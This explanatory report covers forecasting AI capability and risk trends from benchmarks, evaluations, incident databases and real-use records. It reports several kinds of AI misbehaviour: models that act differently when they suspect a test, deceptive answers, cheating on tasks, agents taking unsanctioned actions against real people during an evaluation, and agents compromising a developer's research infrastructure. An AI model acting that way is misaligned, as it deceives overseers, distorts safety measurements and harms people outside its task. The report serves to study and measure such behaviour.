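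Evaluation awareness, by contrast, has increased. Researchers usually measure it by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks that the situation looks like a test. In one experimental training run, the rate of such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6%. If that trend continued through a second run of the same length, the forecast would depend on the scale used to extrapolate the rate.

| What stays constant | Forecast after a second run |
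|---|---|
| The gain in percentage points | 39% |
| The gain in log-odds | 77% |
| The ratio | 212%, which is impossible |

All three forecasts also assume that the developer keeps training the same way. A developer that noticed the rise might remove the exercises that caused it. It might also penalise remarks about testing, which could lower the indicator without making the model any less aware of being tested.

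Results for later models don't clearly continue the series. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13% of the conversations in an automated audit, but this rate can't be added to the series because the model came from a different company and was tested in different scenarios. System cards, which developers publish with new models, compare each model with a few predecessors. But the scenarios change between cards, so combining these comparisons into a long series has the same problems as combining results from different versions of a capability test.

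A fall in one kind of misbehaviour across OpenAI's models implies little about another. OpenAI reported deceptive answers in 4.8% of o3's responses to prompts typical of real use and 2.1% of GPT-5's. Less than a year later, METR found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software. Cheating on hard tasks is different from deceiving users, so the earlier improvement may not have reversed.

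Evaluation awareness can also distort measurements of other propensities. Suppose a model deceives in 10% of tests when it doesn't suspect one and in 2% when it does. If it suspects 2% of tests, the measured rate of deception is

0.02 × 2% + 0.98 × 10% ≈ 9.8%

If awareness rises to 20.6%, the measured deception rate falls to 8.4%, and at 77% it falls to 3.9%. The chart would show deception dropping by more than half, even though the model still deceives 10% of the time when it thinks the situation is real.

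Evaluations sometimes produce unplanned evidence about propensity. During a routine cyber evaluation in July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the open internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. If the runs are treated as independent trials, the rate is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 14%. The runs used several models on one task, under deliberately permissive conditions, so the rate applies only to that setup and can't serve as a starting point for a trend.

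### What incident databases count

Incident records seem closer to what people want to forecast, which is harm in the world. But they include only events that somebody notices, connects to AI and reports, and that a database then accepts.

The AI Incident Database collects events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, and editors decide whether to include it. They group reports about the same event into a single incident and can add old events years later, so the total for a past year may keep rising.

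The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that relies more on automation. Its software scans news from around the world, picks out stories about AI and groups them into events. An event counts as an incident if an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, and as a hazard if it plausibly could have. Because the count is based on news, it can change when journalists cover AI differently, even if nothing else changes.

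Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports about people who misused their models. These reports can contain details that no journalist could obtain, but they cover only selected cases. If a report has twice as many cases as the previous one, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have hired more investigators or decided to write up more of the cases it found.

An interruption to American air traffic in late 2026 shows how hard it can be to classify a single event. tv3.lt's *Įsilaužta į JAV karinių oro pajėgų debesų kompiuterijos sistemą* reports that officials had found one likely cause to be the installation of software patches for flaws discovered by AI. MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act* reports that the transportation secretary blamed an improperly configured router. The two accounts might describe the same fault. The word "indirectly"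 in the OECD's wording could cover the event on the first account, but on the second the event would have nothing to do with AI.

MeriTalk also quotes a congressional staff member who described the public as "hyper aware" of AI threats after a series of outages. When people are this alert, reporters are more likely to ask whether AI was involved, victims are more likely to suspect it, and a database receives more submissions. Attention can fade just as quickly, and the recorded rate may then fall while actual misuse keeps growing.

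These effects multiply:

recorded incidents = events × share noticed × share reported × share accepted

If 20 events happen every year but the share recorded in a database rises from 20% to 45%, the database's annual count rises from 4 to 9. A forecaster who extrapolates that growth is extrapolating the rise in reporting, which has to stop once every event is recorded.

### Date of event and date of disclosure

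In several cases in 2026, AI agents reached external systems without permission. These cases run from April to July on a chart by event date, but from July to September by disclosure date. The delay before disclosure varied widely. AISI detected the activity in its own evaluation on 28 July and disclosed it on 4 August, and even that one-week delay moves the case from July to August on a monthly chart.

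The table uses invented counts for the same months. Two events happen each month from April to July, and people learn about them later.

| | April | May | June | July | August | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosures | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Events known at the end of August | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |

At the end of June, a forecaster would have thought that no such event had ever happened. There were then two disclosures in July and four in August. Extrapolating that doubling gives eight for September, but there were only two. The events themselves had never become more frequent.

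The problem remains when events are plotted by the date they happened. At the end of August, two of the eight events, one from June and one from July, were still secret, so the chart shows a decline that never happened. The most recent months on such a chart nearly always look too low.

Epidemiologists correct for a similar delay between infection and report. If past experience shows that half of all events become public within two months, the forecaster doubles the current count for events that happened two months ago. With so few AI cases, nobody can estimate the pattern of delays well, and the pattern can change suddenly. One prominent disclosure may lead other organisations to search their old logs and report a batch of earlier cases together. A legal duty to report could both shorten the delays and increase the count.

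A usable record would therefore give each case at least two dates. A forecaster could then reconstruct the chart as it stood at any past date and backtest on that version, rather than on one that includes cases added later.

### How much a small count can show

Even if reporting were perfect, small counts would give very uncertain growth rates. Suppose a database records 4 independent incidents in one year and 9 in the next, an increase by a factor of 2.25. If the true rate had not changed, each of the 13 incidents would be equally likely to fall in either year, and a split at least this uneven would happen 27% of the time.

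To find a range for the ratio, a forecaster can first estimate the second year's share of all incidents. Nine out of 13 is 69%, with an exact 95% interval of 39% to 91%. Dividing each end by the remaining share gives the ratio:

0.386 / 0.614 ≈ 0.6 and 0.909 / 0.091 ≈ 10

The data are therefore compatible with anything from a fall of more than a third to a tenfold rise. Projecting the ratio of 2.25 forward two more years gives about 46 incidents a year, while the ends of the interval give about 4 and 900.

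Incidents that share a cause add to the uncertainty. AISI treated the unsanctioned activity in its July evaluation as one incident, but it happened in 10 separate runs. If one of the nine incidents in the example also spanned 10 runs, counting runs would raise the second year's total from 9 to 18 and the apparent growth from 2.25-fold to 4.5-fold. A formula that treats those runs as independent would also give an interval that is much too narrow.

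Chance has less effect on trends in large databases. Stanford University's AI Index reported 233 entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024, up 56% from the year before. The same kind of calculation gives a growth factor between about 1.3 and 1.9, so random variation is an unlikely explanation for the increase. However, the interval accounts only for chance, and it would be just as narrow if the number of harmful events had stayed the same and the editors had received more submissions.

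### Placebo dates

People often attribute a rise in misuse to a milestone, such as the release of a powerful model. To check this, a researcher can test for a break in the trend at the milestone and at placebo dates, when nothing notable happened. If the breaks at the placebo dates are as large as the one at the milestone, the test provides no evidence that the milestone mattered.

In *Coupled-NeuralHP*, Rafe and Das (2026) modelled monthly US patent publications in AI together with Google searches for AI terms. For each month of 2022, they measured how much better two separate models, one for the 12 months before and one for the 12 months after, fitted the data than a single model did. Four of the months contained milestones, including the launch of ChatGPT in November, and the other eight served as placebos.

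The largest improvement came in February, a month with no milestone. The ChatGPT month ranked 11th out of 12. Rafe and Das found no robust break linked to any of the milestones.

The test had little power to detect an effect. If all 12 months were equally likely to rank first, ChatGPT's month would do so by chance 8% of the time, so even a first-place ranking would have missed the usual 5% threshold for significance. Meeting that threshold for one milestone takes at least 19 placebo months. The 12 results are also far from independent, because the 24-month windows of neighbouring months share 23 months.

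Delay is a problem here as well. Rafe and Das dated patents by publication, which in the United States usually comes about 18 months after the application. Most patent filings for inventions inspired by ChatGPT would have been published after their data ended in December 2023, so the study could have missed a real effect.

The result also depended on the choice of measure. When Rafe and Das measured how much the estimated links between patents and searches had changed, instead of how much the fit improved, the ChatGPT month ranked highest. Someone who calculated only the change in those links could have reported a dramatic break.

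The method applied to patents and searches, which are not records of misuse, would also work on incident counts. Suppose someone claims that unauthorised actions by AI agents rose sharply after the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In the invented counts above, the series by event date starts in April and seems to support the claim, but the series by disclosure date starts in July and would suggest a link to whatever was released that month. A fair test would fix the type of date in advance and compare April with at least 19 other months recorded under the same rules.

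## Benchmark trends and records of real use

A benchmark trend can continue and still forecast practical work poorly. Suppose a model's time horizon on a benchmark is *B*, and in real work it succeeds at the same rate on tasks of length *W*. The gap between benchmark and practice is then the ratio *G* = *B*/*W*.

If the gap *G* is constant, *B* and *W* double equally fast, so the benchmark's growth rate also applies to practical work. The gap only delays each milestone, by log₂(*G*) doublings. When horizons double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap delays each milestone by about a year and a half.

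If the gap between the benchmark and practical horizons widens, the benchmark growth rate overstates practical growth. For example, if the benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the ratio between the two horizons doubles every year, then after three years the benchmark horizon has grown about 1,000-fold and the practical one only 128-fold. Forecasters can't determine from benchmark data alone whether the gap is widening.

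### Naam's comparison

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* argues that the gap between benchmark projections and real use is large and widening. In November 2026 he compared the projections with records of how AI agents did on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. The agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The projections were roughly nine hours and six hours, which is 33 and 41 times as long. The original *AI 2027* scenario's projection was too high by a factor of more than 100.

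Naam got the figures of 33 and 41 by converting ECI scores into METR's 80% horizon, so the benchmark side of the comparison is partly an extrapolation too. That extrapolation explains little of the gap. He puts METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring, at four hours, which is still 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's.

Different definitions of human task time could explain more of the gap. METR's times are for skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If the companies' estimates assume such an expert, a factor of only three or four remains. There is no obvious reason for this part of the gap to grow as models improve.

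Naam's claim that the gap grew between June and October is the important one for extrapolation. Only OpenAI's data can show this, because Google's chart covers a single period. At one doubling every 3.6 months, benchmark horizons would have grown about 2.2-fold in those four months. The gap would therefore have widened by only that much even if OpenAI's practical horizon had not grown at all, so supporting the claim requires data precise enough to detect a single doubling.

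### How OpenAI measured success

OpenAI's tasks are the ones its researchers gave to coding agents in their daily work. It counts people who build infrastructure or manage projects as researchers. In September OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

The November report used a different method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) describes the report's main figures as success without human intervention.

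| | September report | November comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January to July | March to October |
| Human help | A success could include it | A success could not include it |
| Monthly points for each task length | At most 7 | At most 8 |

The difference in human help is large. Over the six months before the September report, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Joining the two series would produce an apparent slowdown caused by the stricter definition.

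Some of OpenAI's choices probably make agents look better in real use than they are. Agents probably do best on tasks with a clear outcome, so the records share some of a benchmark's bias towards checkable work. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct. A classifier might count such work as a success, and outsiders can't inspect the sessions to check.

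The samples may also be small. In September, OpenAI dropped any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. With 50 independent sessions, a success rate of 46% has a 95% confidence interval of about 32% to 60%. OpenAI may have had many more sessions for most points, but some monthly changes may still be noise.

June to October was also an unusual period at OpenAI. On 20 July the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August it restricted where researchers could run GPT-6 Astra. If the restriction kept researchers from using the strongest model on some tasks, practical success would have grown more slowly for a reason unrelated to the models' capabilities.

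### Why the 80% threshold matters

OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check of Naam's argument. In March, agents succeeded on 23% of tasks lasting two to four hours and 13% of tasks lasting four to eight hours. In October, the rates were 46% and 35%. If typical tasks in the two groups last 2.8 and 5.7 hours, one can draw METR's S-shaped curve through each month's two rates.

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's frontier has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the ECI. By the rule of thumb of five points per doubling, this rate gives 1.9 doublings in seven months.

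| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March, from OpenAI's rates | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October, from OpenAI's rates | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| Doublings in practice | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Doublings implied by the index | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Growth of the gap | 1.4-fold | 2.9-fold |

At 50% success, the practical horizon doubled about every five months. The gap widened a little, but the data are so rough that this could easily be error. At 80% success, the horizon barely grew and the gap almost tripled. Naam's case for a widening gap therefore depends heavily on which success rate he uses.

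The 80% estimates are much less reliable because they require extending the curve from tasks of two hours or more down to a quarter of an hour. The close match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because his figure includes an upward adjustment and the table's figure does not.

The two horizons grew at different rates because the curve became flatter. Doubling a task's length halved the odds of success in March but reduced them by only a little over a third in October. One possible reason is that some tasks fail however good the agent is, perhaps because the researcher's request was ambiguous or a tool was broken. The next table shows how such tasks affect the measured horizon if the odds of success on all other tasks halve with each doubling of length.

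| Share of tasks that always fail | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% of the true value | 100% of the true value |
| 10% | 80% | 50% |
| 15% | 70% | 25% |
| 20% | 60% | None, at any length |

If that share had risen from 10% to 15% between June and October, the measured 80% horizon would have halved even if the agents had not changed. That drop would have offset nearly four months of progress at the rate seen on the benchmark.

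Naam raised his estimate for OpenAI to allow for impossible tasks and faulty tools, and found that this uncertainty did not change his main conclusions much. Whether to adjust at all depends on the question. Someone comparing models with a benchmark should remove requests that nobody could have carried out, but an employer who wants to replace staff should keep the ambiguous ones, because a good colleague would have asked what the request meant.

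### When the mix of tasks changes

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If researchers assign harder tasks as agents improve, the average can hide the improvement.

| | Success in spring | Share of tasks in spring | Success in autumn | Share of tasks in autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier type | 70% | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Harder type | 20% | 40% | 30% | 60% |
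| All tasks | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

Agents' success rates rose by ten points on both types of task between spring and autumn, but the average stayed at 50% because the share of harder tasks grew. With the spring shares held fixed, the autumn average would be 60%. Anyone with success rates by type at both dates can therefore remove the effect of the changing mix.

At OpenAI, from August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Grouping tasks by length only partly accounts for such differences, because two tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

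*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that people are delegating harder work to AI. Among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the share who had submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold during the first half of 2026. However, that share also rises when people make more requests, even if the requests are no harder. If one request in a hundred is that long, a user who makes ten requests has about a 10% chance of submitting at least one, and a user who makes a hundred has a 63% chance.

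The mix of tasks at OpenAI may equally have become easier. Between January and August, some of the most notable growth in agent use there was in monitoring runs and giving technical help, where agents succeed unusually often (79% and 72%). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) says that researchers may also have learned which tasks to delegate. Both changes would raise the average success rate, so practical capability could have grown more slowly than the success rates suggest. Without success rates by type of task for the spring, it isn't possible to say which effect was larger.

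Claude's share of the work in Anthropic's AI research and development has grown much faster than any time horizon. Anthropic estimates that the share led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude leads a task when it does most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The share grew more than 26-fold in six months, while a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would grow about threefold. One reason for caution is that Claude supplied some of the ratings. A share that starts near zero can also rise very steeply once models can handle tasks of ordinary length, and its growth has to slow before it reaches 100%.

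OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures don't necessarily conflict, because they use different units. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark scores may be good enough to rank models without showing how much better one is than another. The same problem affects records of real use. From March to October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose by almost the same number of percentage points on its two groups of tasks (23 and 22), but it doubled on the shorter tasks and rose 2.7-fold on the longer ones. Whether a gap is constant can depend on the unit, so a forecaster should choose the unit that matters for the decision before looking at the trend.

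### How realistic the benchmark tasks are

Critics of METR's chart had predicted a gap like Naam's from the tasks alone. Witkin notes that in METR's 2025 study no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and thinks this should have been the headline result. That result suggests that the published horizons were too long for ordinary work. But Kwa and colleagues found that models were improving at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks, which is consistent with a constant gap. The newest model they tested was from early 2025, so their test can't rule out that the gap began to widen later.

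Witkin also objects that models may have seen some answers in training. Of the 170 tasks in the study, 97 came from a collection in which about a third of the tasks have public solutions. This could make the trend too steep if newer models have memorised more of the answers. When METR left out public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by a little less than half, which gives an idea of how large the error could be. An error of that size matters for a one-year trend but can't explain a 33-fold gap.

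Witkin also criticizes how METR recruited and paid the people it timed. He estimates that there were about three per task, mostly from METR staff's professional network, and METR paid them by the hour, which rewards slow work. METR also paid bonuses for finishing successfully and quickly, so the direction of any bias is unclear. A bias that lengthened all the times by the same factor would not change the doubling time. Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that one of the chart's authors has publicly defended its central findings against criticism of the method.

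*Misplaced panic over AI progress*, which Marcus wrote after METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview had caused alarm, objects to the 50% success rate, arguing that a model that fails half the time is not reliable enough for most jobs. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, but Marcus notes that there are no data for 95% or 99%. On METR's curve, the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If the same curve held up to 99%, the 99% horizon would be about 100 to 380 times shorter than the 50% horizon, and a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of 6 to 24 minutes.

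Even a short horizon at 99% success could grow quickly. As long as the curve stays equally steep, the horizons at every success rate double equally fast, so requiring more reliability adds another constant gap. OpenAI's rates are some evidence that the curve is flattening in real work. If that continues, the benchmark's 50% trend will overstate progress most for the jobs that need the most reliability.

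Marcus also doubts that the doubling will last. He likens this to expecting a baby who doubled in weight in four months to keep doing so until college. METR's researchers do not assume endless doubling either. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2025), METR's Becker said that straight lines on a logarithmic chart are a useful default because they have held across large changes in scale, but that the trend could break in either direction.

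When METR announced the 2025 results, Kwa and colleagues cautioned that models could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance, and that it was unclear how the rapid gains corresponded to real-world impact. Models' poor results on METR's newer judgment tasks are another reason not to apply the trend to all work.

### From coding activity to finished software

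A correct forecast of what agents can do in practice may still be a poor guide to what companies produce. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. The 180% is the largest increase they found, so the typical difference may be smaller. Releases may also lag behind the code that goes into them.

A simple calculation shows how such a difference can arise. Suppose coding makes up a share *c* of the work behind a release, AI makes it *s* times as fast, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

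1 / (1 − *c* + *c*/*s*)

If activity is a fair measure of speed, an increase of 180% means that coding is 2.8 times as fast (*s* = 2.8). This raises output by 30% if coding is about 36% of the work. Doubling coding speed from there, to 5.6 times the original, would raise output by only another 9%. Even infinitely fast coding would raise output to no more than 1.56 times the starting level.

In this example, the gap between coding speed and output widens steadily, although a coding benchmark might show perfect exponential growth. OpenAI expects something similar in its own research. In September it wrote that the hardest tasks to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its measures of activity. Agents' daily running time per researcher has since increased elevenfold to 5.7 eight-hour workdays, but as The Rundown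 AI points out, running time is a poor measure of the quality of the results.

Checking could become one of the slow steps. OpenAI released a set of AI-generated mathematical results on 6 October. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. If AI also speeds up checking, design and testing, the ceiling in the example rises, and output could grow faster than its recent trend suggests. To predict releases, a forecaster therefore has to follow the slowest parts of the work as well as the coding.
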